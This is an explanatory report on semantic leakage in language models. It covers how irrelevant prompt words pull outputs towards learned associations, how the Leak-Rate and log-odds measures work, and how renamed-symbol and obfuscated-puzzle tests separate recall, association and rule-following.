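# Semantic leakage from training data in language models, and how to measure it

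## What semantic leakage is and why invented symbols can reveal it

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but a man's favourite colour has no bearing on his job. The paper calls this effect semantic leakage. In this report, the term means the influence of a word's learned associations on a model's output when the task makes those associations irrelevant. A learned association is a link between words or ideas that a model acquired because they occur together in its training text.

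The same researchers collected odder cases. In one, a model gave a man who liked koalas "eucalyptus leaves" as his favourite food. In another, a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle, although the idiom has nothing to do with feet. The researchers define leakage as an "undue influence" from words in the prompt, meaning that the prompt and output are closer in meaning than one would expect in natural text. Detecting it therefore takes a comparison. One runs the prompt with and without the suspect word and checks which output is closer in meaning to that word. The run without the word is a control condition, a version of the test that differs only in the factor under study.

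A word can affect a model's answer just by being present in the prompt, so the bus driver need not be a guess about what job a man who likes yellow would have. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this with prompts in which the liking belongs to somebody else. For example, the prompt says that Henry likes koalas, and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. The liking still affected the answers of all nine models, and in four of them the effect was stronger than when both sentences concerned one man. Eight of the nine models were small, but Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in much stronger ones. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was given "lighthouse" as a secret word that it was not to hint at, it wrote a story about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Short jokes did not reveal the secret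 word, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was.

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) raises the possibility that leakage helps make a text coherent, and notes that the result need not be incorrect or harmful. Leakage becomes a problem when the answer should depend on something other than the leaked association.

### How a model comes by its associations

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function. Training on text sets the function's adjustable numbers, called weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which keeps "glass" whole but splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen". The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later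 calculations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that this list starts out generic, and each layer of the network revises it by mixing in information from surrounding tokens. The numbers that represent "works as a" can therefore include information from "yellow".

Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. After training, the model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Further training on examples of good answers turns the model into a chatbot.

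Terra Blevins, one of the researchers behind the yellow example, connects leakage with this training method. In *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, Blevins tells Beeker that much of what models learn this way is "very surface level" and that concepts "get entangled in the model space". This plausibly explains where the associations come from, but it leaves open what else a model can do. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. A network may have to learn general procedures to predict well.

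A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The model uses each step to compute the next, so it can work through problems too long for a single pass through the network. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### An irrelevant word and an overruled one

The yellow prompt shows leakage in the narrow sense, where a word with no bearing on the question steers the output. No occupation would have been a correct answer to that prompt. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) studies leakage in a broader sense, which occurs when associations from training replace the prompt's rules. Its prompts gave ordinary words new meanings, such as "France" for a plus sign, and then set a sum in the new notation. These words are essential to the task, but the prompt has overruled their familiar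 meanings.

The broad claim needs its own tests, because evidence for the narrow kind of leakage does not automatically support it. Holtzman and West suggest that in open-ended writing a little leakage can break ties between options that the model favours about equally. A sum has only one correct answer, so there is no such tie to break. A model might drift towards jobs associated with yellow when nothing else determines the choice, and still follow a definition strictly when it has one.

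### Memorisation, contamination and knowledge

Three other effects of training are easy to confuse with leakage. One is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces training text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports recovering very large amounts of text from some books, including works by Lewis Carroll and J. K. Rowling, and reconstructing a heavily memorised book from a single opening passage. In leakage, the model produces "school bus driver" because of the words that generally appear with "yellow", without copying any passage.

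Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test question but share its logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found semantic duplicates for every problem in one set of programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in another. When they trained models on such duplicates at roughly the natural rate, about four items in 10,000, scores on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions that had no duplicate in the added data. Contamination thus tends to make a model look better than it is, while leakage tends to make it look worse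 on questions with a right answer.

The link between yellow and school buses that produced the strange job is the same one a model needs to correctly answer what colour American school buses are. An association is therefore leakage only when it doesn't fit the task. Knowledge can still spoil a measurement. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle that asks the solver to work out the rules of Welsh from a few translated sentences. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so its correct answer would reveal little about its ability to work out rules.

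### Three routes to an answer

Suppose a prompt invents a notation in which *brin* means 4, *tol* means 7, *sef* means 1 and *ka* means plus, and then asks for *brin ka tol*. The right answer is *sef sef*, because 4 plus 7 is 11.

A model could answer by recall, if its training text contained this question or one very like it. It could answer by association, writing whatever usually accompanies such words or such a prompt. Or it could answer by rule application, using the definitions and rules stated in the prompt to look up the three words, add, and write the result back in the notation. Rule application also draws on training, since the prompt doesn't include the fact that 4 and 7 make 11, but that knowledge is legitimate. The notation tests whether the model follows the prompt's definitions when it uses that knowledge.

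New symbols should block the first two routes. No training text contains a question written in newly invented notation, and if *brin* and *ka* mean nothing, no familiar meaning competes with the stated one. An invented symbol chosen to have no useful prior meaning is called a neutral symbol. Another method, obfuscation, renames the symbols in an existing problem but keeps the steps of the solution the same. Khouja and colleagues did this to puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad by systematically exchanging the letters of each puzzle's language, so that knowing Welsh, for example, is little help with a Welsh puzzle.

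Neutral symbols are meant to keep association out of the test, but De Leeuw and colleagues also used misleading symbols, which reveal any association that is present. A misleading symbol has a familiar meaning that conflicts with the one the prompt assigns. One of their dictionaries makes "what" stand for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, and so on, so the sum 34825 + 6071 is written "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". Applying the dictionary gives the correct answer, 40,896. A model that followed the words' familiar meanings would give the wrong answer "Paris", called the default answer.

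### Why a new symbol may not be new

The blocking is imperfect because almost every reasonably short string of Latin letters has appeared on the Internet, according to *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025). Even the notation above uses existing words: *brin* is French for a strand, *tol* is Dutch for a toll, and *ka* is the ancient Egyptian name for a part of the soul.

Even a truly new string reaches the model in familiar pieces. GPT-4o splits the invented Italian word *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is an Italian diminutive ending. Sound may matter too. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models whether made-up words suggested, for example, something sharp or something round. The models beat the baseline on 68.4% of such pairs of opposites when scored against patterns known from human ratings.

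Chen and colleagues, however, found little of this in their Italian experiments. Models had to choose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. Their choices agreed with those of human participants between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, and only one result was clearly above chance. A much simpler program that compares overlapping strings of letters agreed with them 66.3% of the time. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jeong and colleagues chose sounds with strong associations, while the Italian words were not designed that way. Both studies also asked models to guess at a meaning. A prompt that states the meaning leaves less room for guessing, so neither result shows that the sound of *brin* would affect a model's arithmetic. The results do mean that experimenters have to check whether a symbol is neutral.

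A model can also recall a problem whose names have been changed. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a renamed textbook problem is a semantic duplicate of the original. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), for example, uses the invented name ZENT for the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The prompt defines ZENT by a table of inputs and outputs. A model that does equally well with both names is evidently not relying on the name, but it may have recognised XOR from the table.

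### Four explanations of a wrong answer

De Leeuw and colleagues gave the sentence about the capital of France to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model treated the sentence as an addition problem and answered 9,496. That is the sum of 3,425 and 6,071, the numbers left when the 8, which the dictionary had written as "the", is dropped from the problem. Most likely the model added correctly but lost the 8 when translating the sentence. Why it lost the 8 is much less clear.

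The error could be leakage. In ordinary English "the" carries little content, so a model that partly reads the sum as a sentence might skip it. The summary of o3's chain of thought did mention Paris. Alternatively, the model may be unable to reliably carry out a dozen substitutions in a row, whatever the symbols.

The notation might also be hard for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. When Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either original or obfuscated versions of six fairly easy puzzles, performance was 5.7% lower on the obfuscated ones, probably because the spelling was unfamiliar. Models have a further difficulty because an invented word may be split into several tokens, as when GPT-4o splits *silargloipe* into four.

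o3's wrong sum may also have been chance. Models' answers vary from run to run, even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o, at temperature zero with a plain prompt, gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Those items had no correct answer, so sums should vary less, but a single wrong sum is still weak evidence. De Leeuw and colleagues themselves call it a single data point, and they ran each prompt in their main experiment ten times.

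The usual summary figure, the novelty gap, does not separate these causes. It is accuracy on the familiar version of a task minus accuracy on the unfamiliar version, in percentage points. If a model gets 95% of ordinary sums right and 80% of the same sums in a private notation, the gap is 15 points, and leakage may account for all of it or none. Separating the causes requires control conditions that vary one cause while holding some of the others fixed.

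### What "reasoning" means

Disputes about such errors often turn into disputes about whether models reason, so "reasoning" needs a testable definition. Here, a model reasons about a task to the extent that it gets its answers by applying rules. The sign of this is that its answers stay correct when the symbols are renamed and change when the rules change. This is close to the definition that Khouja and colleagues attribute to many experts, the ability to apply abstract rules to derive new judgments. It also fits a distinction that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, between steps that depend on the particular content, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", and steps that work the same way whatever the content.

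Some philosophers set a stricter standard for inference. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) uses "inference" to mean a person's reasoning with beliefs. For example, I recall that it rained last night, I know that rain makes the streets wet, and I conclude that the streets are wet. His Taking Condition adds that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion "because of that fact". On this view, a system without beliefs cannot infer anything, even if it does arithmetic correctly. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects the condition, arguing that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and argue from the performance of AI models that many reasoning tasks do not require symbolic reasoning.

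An experiment with invented symbols cannot decide between these views. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude too much when they infer from their models' wrong sums that such systems have no genuine reasoning capacities. People make similar errors, accepting an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable, yet few would infer that people cannot reason. In the operational sense, reasoning comes in degrees, and a model may follow a rule reliably when the symbols have one set of names but not when they have another.

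## Measuring how far an irrelevant word pulls the output

Gonen and colleagues created a score, the Leak-Rate, that compares outputs with and without the suspect word. Several later studies adopted it.

### How the Leak-Rate works

In the koala example, the control prompt is "His favorite food is". The test prompt adds a sentence containing the suspect word, called the concept, before it: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The model completes both prompts, and a separate program scores how similar each completion is to the word "koalas". The pair of prompts gets 1 if the test completion is more similar to the concept, 0 if the control completion is, and 0.5 if they are equally similar. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, as a percentage.

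The similarity scores usually come from an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of related meaning. If *a* and *b* are two such lists, their cosine similarity is

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

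Here are four pairs with made-up outputs and similarity values:

| Concept | Control output | Test output | Control similarity | Test similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koalas | pizza | eucalyptus leaves | 0.15 | 0.62 | 1 |
| yellow | teacher | electrician | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1 |
| ants | pasta | pasta | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| doctor | "Imagine" | "Yesterday" | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

The average is 2.5 / 4, a Leak-Rate of 62.5%. If the concept had no effect, the test output should be closer to the concept about as often as the control output is, so the baseline is 50%.

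Suppose the concept pulls a fraction *q* of the outputs towards itself and the rest split evenly. The Leak-Rate is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, so *q* is twice the Leak-Rate minus one. A Leak-Rate of 62.5% would therefore mean that 25% of outputs leak, not 62.5%.

### What the first study found

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, using concepts such as colours, animals, foods, occupations and idioms. They ran the prompts on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama family, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, generally sampling ten outputs per prompt at each temperature. They kept only the text up to the first full stop and deleted the prompt wherever a model had repeated it.

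They scored similarity in three ways. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, SentenceBERT compares one embedding per text, and the third method used OpenAI's own embedding model. Every model had a Leak-Rate above 50% on all three, with rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. GPT-4o scored 76.9% with BERTScore, 70.4% with SentenceBERT and 85.0% with OpenAI's embeddings. By the formula above, the concept would have pulled between 41% and 70% of GPT-4o's outputs, depending on the method.

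Llama models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, leaked more than the same models without it. Llama 3 8B's leak rate, measured with BERTScore, rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except Llama 2 13B. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning rewards answers that sound specific, and a leaked detail makes an answer less generic. The Llama models also leaked most at temperature zero, so leakage is not a by-product of random sampling.

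For a human check, two English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study read pairs of outputs and chose which was more related to the concept, or neither. Their judgments gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic methods. The two people agreed well with each other, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their agreement with BERTScore was only 0.39, so BERTScore is decent for estimating an average but unreliable for judging any single output.

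The effect also appeared outside short English prompts. When the researchers translated the prompts into Hebrew and Chinese, or switched from one of those languages to English halfway through, human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4%. Asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o wrote about a seaside town, seashells and playful dolphins. Across 23 such names, the Leak-Rate was between 60.9% and 78.7%, even after the researchers removed the name from the stories. A request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced one for blueberry pancakes, and a request for a recipe to cook in a white pan produced one for chicken alfredo.

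These figures come from prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke leakage, using concepts with strong and obvious associations, so they are not estimates of how often a model leaks in ordinary use.

### Model size and mood

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* tested the expectation that small models leak less because they are too limited to learn the associations. It ran the same 109 prompts, plus 720 new ones about colours, on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The smallest model usually had the lowest or second-lowest Leak-Rate, but the largest usually did not have the highest.

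The smallest model's outputs suggest that its Leak-Rate was low because the first sentence of the prompt had little effect on it. The model continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was charcoal black or emerald green. A low Leak-Rate can therefore result from a failure to use the context.

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found the opposite trend in Llama models without instruction tuning. On their hand-written prompts, the Leak-Rate fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. Holtzman and West, using stories and a different test, found no leakage in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters but a lot at 70 billion. In their default set-up, the same model writes the stories and guesses the word behind them, so a small model may also score low because it guesses badly. The three studies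 used different models, prompts and measures, and don't establish a general effect of size.

Köprü and colleagues mainly studied "expression leakage", in which the emotional tone of an irrelevant sentence carries over into the output. They wrote 60 control prompts, such as "Her passion is", and put a positive, neutral or negative sentence in front of each one. The negative sentence for this prompt was "I lost my keys on the way here." A program trained to classify the sentiment of Twitter posts estimated how positive or negative each output was. They counted an output as leaking if the program gave the added sentence's sentiment a higher probability for that output than for the control output.

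All 12 models leaked, at rates between 65% and 77%, where 50% means no effect. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference. With that instruction, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 65% to 60% on the hand-written prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on a second set, which the researchers generated automatically from web text. Instruction tuning lowered the rate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 67% on the hand-written prompts but raised it from 64% to 72% on the generated ones. Which kind of model appears to leak more can evidently depend on how the prompts were produced.

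### A concept that belongs to somebody else

Leakage occurs even when a prompt describes one person and asks about another, so it can't come only from the model building a profile of the person described, such as inferring that a man who likes koalas might eat oddly. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen and colleagues wrote each of their 246 prompts in three versions: with pronouns, with the same name in both sentences, and with two different names, such as Henry and Michael. Every model's Leak-Rate was above 50% even with different names.

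They then applied the idea to gender by asking the model for the likely gender of a person described in a sentence. They collected 124 concepts stereotypically linked to women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and 21 neutral ones. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the concept is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The control for the indirect condition was "Someone was walking down the street".

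Even in the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, the indirect shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as the direct one.

For the four models without instruction tuning, Chen and colleagues also measured the effect before the model wrote anything. They gave the model only the first sentence and read off the probabilities of every possible next token. P(F) is the total probability of tokens such as "She" and "female", and P(M) is the total for "He" and "male". The log-odds shift, written ΔLOR, is

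ΔLOR = log [P(F) / P(M)] with the concept − log [P(F) / P(M)] in the control

The full formula adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the control sentence gives female tokens a probability of 10% and male tokens 20%, and the sentence with the cosmetics store gives each 15%. The odds double from 0.5 to 1, and the shift is log 1 − log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, as it is for any doubling. For concepts associated with men, the researchers reversed the sign, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype.

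The average shift was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, so shopping at the store multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and walking past it multiplied them by about 1.9. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts moved the odds in the stereotyped direction.

The indirect result is better evidence of leakage. People who shop at cosmetics stores are more often women, so a model that reflects this is using relevant information, even if one would prefer it to abstain. Walking past the store gives far less information about the person, yet the shift was nearly as large.

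In the indirect condition, the neutral concepts also moved the odds towards female tokens, by 0.11 to 0.23 depending on the model, although they have no stereotype to leak. Chen and colleagues attribute this to control sentences that don't quite match the test sentences. The error cancels when they average the concepts for women and men, but it makes the separate figure for women too high and the one for men too low.

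### Where the Leak-Rate can mislead

The log-odds shift records how far a word moves the probabilities, whereas the Leak-Rate records only the direction of each change. In the table above, "electrician" scores a hundredth of a point above "teacher", but the Leak-Rate counts it as much as "eucalyptus leaves". Two models could have the same Leak-Rate even if one drifts slightly towards the concept and the other writes about nothing else. However, calculating the log-odds shift requires access to the model's probabilities and a short list of relevant tokens, so it works for "she" and "he" but not for a favourite food.

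A Leak-Rate of 50% doesn't prove that a word had no effect, because a word can push the output away from itself. If it attracted half of a model's outputs and repelled the other half, the Leak-Rate could be exactly 50%. Holtzman and West showed this repulsion with a forced-choice test. A model wrote stories while holding different secret words, and a guesser, usually the same model, had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to avoid everything associated with its word, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time. The stories had moved so far from the word that the guesser usually picked the wrong one.

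Leak-Rate depends heavily on the embedding model used to measure it. For GPT-4o's outputs in Chinese, Gonen and colleagues got a Leak-Rate of 48.9% with SentenceBERT, which would mean no leakage, and 80.8% with OpenAI's embeddings, probably because SentenceBERT learned mostly from English text. English results also vary with the metric. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked the most of the four on the original English prompts according to BERTScore (83.0%) and the least according to SentenceBERT (73.9%). The same paper concludes that Qwen models leak more than Llama models, partly by comparing its SentenceBERT scores with those of Gonen and colleagues. That comparison is unreliable because the two studies used different versions of SentenceBERT.

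Köprü and colleagues make the more basic objection that comparing a single word with a whole sentence is ill-defined, because it assumes that the two embeddings are comparable. But the human judges also found the test outputs closer to the concept, so the effect is not an artifact of the embeddings, though its exact size may be.

Repetition can inflate the score without any leakage. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to copy phrases, so when a prompt described a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it made the candles "tangerine orange" too. Another Qwen model, told that a house was painted green, went on to call it a "green house", which is sensible but still counts as leakage. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. About a third of its replies restated the prompt or commented on it, including one that called a question about horses a trick. They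 had to instruct Gemini more strictly to supply only the missing words.

Gonen and colleagues report that their Leak-Rates exceed 50% with p below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They could hardly have reached that figure without counting repeated outputs from the same prompt as independent evidence. The effect is still not in doubt, because a Leak-Rate of 76.9% across 109 separate prompts would put p at around one in a billion. Differences of two or three points between models are much less certain.

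Finally, the test prompt has an extra sentence that the control lacks, and any opening sentence might change the answer, as the neutral concepts did in the gender experiment. The forced-choice test avoids this because both stories come from prompts that differ only in the word. When Holtzman and West told models "Your word is" and the word, with no request for secrecy, the guesser matched word and story 97% to 100% of the time for four models and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. For short jokes the results stayed between 46% and 55%, which shows that the test returns to chance when there is nothing to find. The forced-choice test has its own biases, however. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time when it saw the stories in only one order, so the researchers had to show every pair in both orders.

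### When is the influence undue?

The Leak-Rate compares a model's output with another output of the same model. The calculation uses no human writing, so it doesn't test whether the link between prompt and output is stronger than in natural text, which is what "undue" means in Gonen and colleagues' definition. The people in the study judged outputs but didn't write any.

People expect a sentence to be there for a reason, so someone asked to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a" might well take the yellow as a hint and write "school bus driver". If most people did, the model's answer would match natural text, and by the researchers' definition it wouldn't be leakage, even if the Leak-Rate were high. Researchers can check for this by having people complete the same control and test prompts and comparing their Leak-Rate with the model's.

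Psychologists have long studied priming, the effect of an earlier word on the response to a later one, but their experiments rarely involve free writing. In *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), for example, 40 English speakers sorted words into living and nonliving things, and were faster and more accurate with words they had already seen. This shows that earlier words affect people's responses, but not what people would write about a man who likes yellow.

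Nadkarni and Omar's *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* reports interim results from 47 doctors, medical students and other clinicians who diagnosed the same short cases as 22 language models. In one case, a young man has had fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the intended answer is a common respiratory infection. A second version adds that he came back from Nigeria a week ago, which brings malaria to mind. Across 21 such cases, the added detail raised the share of clinicians choosing the tempting diagnosis from 2.0% to 27.8%. The share rose from 1.4% to 84.9% for the models overall, and from 0.1% to 59.4% for the three strongest.

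With their reasoning modes switched off, as in this study, the models were thus far more easily swayed than people. The result doesn't carry over directly to leakage, because a trip to Nigeria is real evidence of malaria, so the study measures excessive weight on a relevant detail. The result also depends on the researchers being right that malaria remains the less probable diagnosis. The clinicians' answers mostly matched the intended ones without the detail, but only 54.6% matched with it.

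This report defines leakage as the influence of a word that the task itself makes irrelevant, so identifying it doesn't require human data. Henry's liking for koalas is no evidence about Michael's diet, regardless of what people would write. But a writer might still feel that two neighbouring sentences should be related, and only a task with a right answer that doesn't depend on the word rules out that justification. For open-ended prompts, the Leak-Rate shows that a word influenced the output, but deciding whether the influence was undue requires a judgment about what the output should have been.

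### From a similar output to a learned association

The output changed when the researchers added the word, so the experiment establishes that something about the changed prompt was the cause, but the role of a learned association is inferred.

The inference depends on a similarity score from a separate embedding model with its own training text. A high similarity between "koalas" and "eucalyptus leaves" means that the embedding model has linked the two. GPT-4o presumably has too, since so much writing about koalas mentions eucalyptus, but the Leak-Rate does not measure what GPT-4o learned from. Copying a phrase from the prompt also raises the score, and that requires no association.

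Chen and colleagues also checked their gender labels against GloVe, an older set of word embeddings calculated from how often words occur together in a large collection of text. All 124 concepts were closer to the expected gender, though some only barely. This confirms that the associations exist in ordinary writing, but that collection is not the tested models' training data. Even finding the words together in a model's own training data would show only that the model could have learned the link there. Tracing an answer back to particular documents takes other methods.

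## Renaming the symbols and keeping the problem

Measuring the Leak-Rate requires someone to judge what a model should have written. Obfuscation avoids this by using problems with known answers and comparing a model's accuracy under the old and new names. A solver that relied only on the prompt would do equally well with both, so the difference in accuracy, called the novelty gap, roughly estimates how much the familiar names helped.

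If a model loses accuracy when gibberish replaces Welsh, it can no longer use what it knows about Welsh, but nothing has misled it. Obfuscation measures how well the model performs without its learned associations. A test needs misleading symbols to show that those associations pull the model towards a wrong answer.

### Respelling a language without breaking the puzzle

Khouja and colleagues swapped letters rather than whole words in their Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, because the rules a solver must work out often concern parts of words, such as endings. They treated combinations like the English "sh" as one letter and made the same swaps throughout each puzzle and its answers.

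Most random exchanges of letters would ruin a puzzle. One puzzle, for example, is about the Turkish ending that means "without", which has four forms. It is *-siz* when the word's last vowel is e or i, *-suz* when it is o or u, *-süz* when it is ö or ü, and *-sız* when it is a or ı (an i without its dot). So *ev* is a house and *evsiz* is homeless, while *tuz* is salt and *tuzsuz* is unsalted. The ending's vowel always matches the word's last vowel in lip shape and in how far forward or back the tongue is.

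Swapping whole pairs of vowels preserves this pattern. If e and i trade places with o and u, *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tizsiz*, and the vowels still match. A careless swap might turn e into a and i into ö, which gives *avsöz*. Because a and ö have no similarity in sound, the solver would have to memorize the pairings and guess any that the examples didn't show. This would make the respelled puzzle harder than the original for reasons unrelated to knowing Turkish.

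Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each of 82 problems. Some letters can trade places freely within a set, and others have to move together. For the consonant pairs p/b, t/d and k/g, moving whole pairs allows 3! = 6 arrangements, while shuffling p, t, k and b, d, g separately allows 3! × 3! = 36. They kept loanwords that help solvers get started, such as *bòkòsè* in the language Taa, which many contestants had recognised as "box". They also replaced the name of the language with "Language X". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

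### Original, obfuscated and worst-case scores

Each problem has the original spelling and up to six respelled versions. Let *L*(*k*, *p*) be 1 if the model gets sub-question *k* exactly right in version *p*, and 0 otherwise, where version 0 is the original. For a question with *m* sub-questions and six respellings, the scores are

original = (1/*m*) Σₖ *L*(*k*, 0)

obfuscated = (1/6*m*) Σₖ Σₚ *L*(*k*, *p*), with *p* running from 1 to 6

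worst case = (1/*m*) minₚ Σₖ *L*(*k*, *p*)

The benchmark averages these scores over the questions in each problem and then over the 82 problems. Suppose a question has four sub-questions, and a model gets three right in the original spelling and 3, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 right in the six respellings. Its original score is 3/4, or 0.75, its obfuscated score is 13/24, or 0.54, and its worst-case score is 1/4, or 0.25.

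The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, but the highest score on the respelled ones was 0.48, by OpenAI's GPT-5. Longer reasoning helped. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.30 on the respelled puzzles without its thinking mode and 0.44 with it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.13 with reasoning set to low and 0.31 with it set to high. At the low setting, though, 1,208 of its 6,995 responses were empty, typically because it ran out of tokens.

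GPT-5's worst-case score was 0.29, which Khouja and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But chance alone would lower this score. The questions average about six sub-questions each. If a model had a 48% chance of getting each sub-question right, whatever the spelling, its worst result over six versions would average about 0.23. Real questions differ in difficulty (GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest level and below 0.31 on the hardest), so GPT-5's results should vary less than this model's. Chance probably explains part of the fall from 0.48 to 0.29, and running one version six times would show how much.

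### What caused the drop

Khouja and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to knowledge of the original languages, and they ran several checks on this.

They removed the examples that a solver needs, to test whether models could answer from knowledge alone. GPT-4o got 8% of the original sub-questions right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. In one case, GPT-4o produced the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales" with nothing in the prompt to derive it from. This is good evidence that respelling blocks recall. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap in normal use, when the examples are present and a little knowledge of a language might help a model interpret them. Neither model was a reasoning model.

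A finer version of this check removes a single example. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) analysed 53 UK Olympiad puzzles and found that 46 had at least one example with a word that was needed for some question and appeared in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions depend on it. The researchers deleted such examples and told three frontier models to abstain if they lacked information. The models rarely abstained and often answered correctly. They may have known the language or the puzzle, but they may also have worked out the missing word from related forms, because the researchers counted anything between two spaces as a word and ignored shared stems and endings. Deleting the same examples from respelled puzzles would help separate these explanations, since knowing Pali would then be of little use.

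The randomised trial with 172 people tested whether respelling makes the puzzles harder for humans too. The participants spoke only English and had a university degree, and each had up to 45 minutes for one of the six easy problems. The average score was 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the respelled ones, a drop of 5.7 points. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, with p = 0.041 on one test and 0.059 on another. About half of the participants did no better than random guessing, which would have scored 9%.

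The trial still weakens the case that the gap comes from knowledge. The participants presumably knew no Kabyle or Warlpiri, so losing knowledge of those languages can't explain why their scores dropped. On the same six problems, reasoning models dropped by about 5.8 points, roughly as much as people did. The average drop across all the models was larger, although the paper gives it as 8.6 points in one place and 12.8 in another. The strange look of the text could therefore account for the whole drop for reasoning models on easy puzzles in obscure languages. Nobody has measured the human drop on the harder puzzles, so one can't subtract six points from the benchmark's overall gap and attribute the rest to knowledge.

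Another possible cause is tokenisation, because respelled words break into less familiar fragments. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from Cohere, by putting dashes between the letters or by making each letter a separate token:

| Input to Aya-23-35B | Original | Respelled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
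| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

Neither change raised the scores, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the gap. But the model failed more than 90% of the original puzzles, so the check could show very little. The dashes did remove most of the gap, probably because the changes made the puzzles harder for a model that already scored low, rather than because tokenisation had caused the gap. The number of responses the researchers couldn't process also rose from 32 to about 290 out of 10,765. The check would need repeating on a model that can solve the puzzles.

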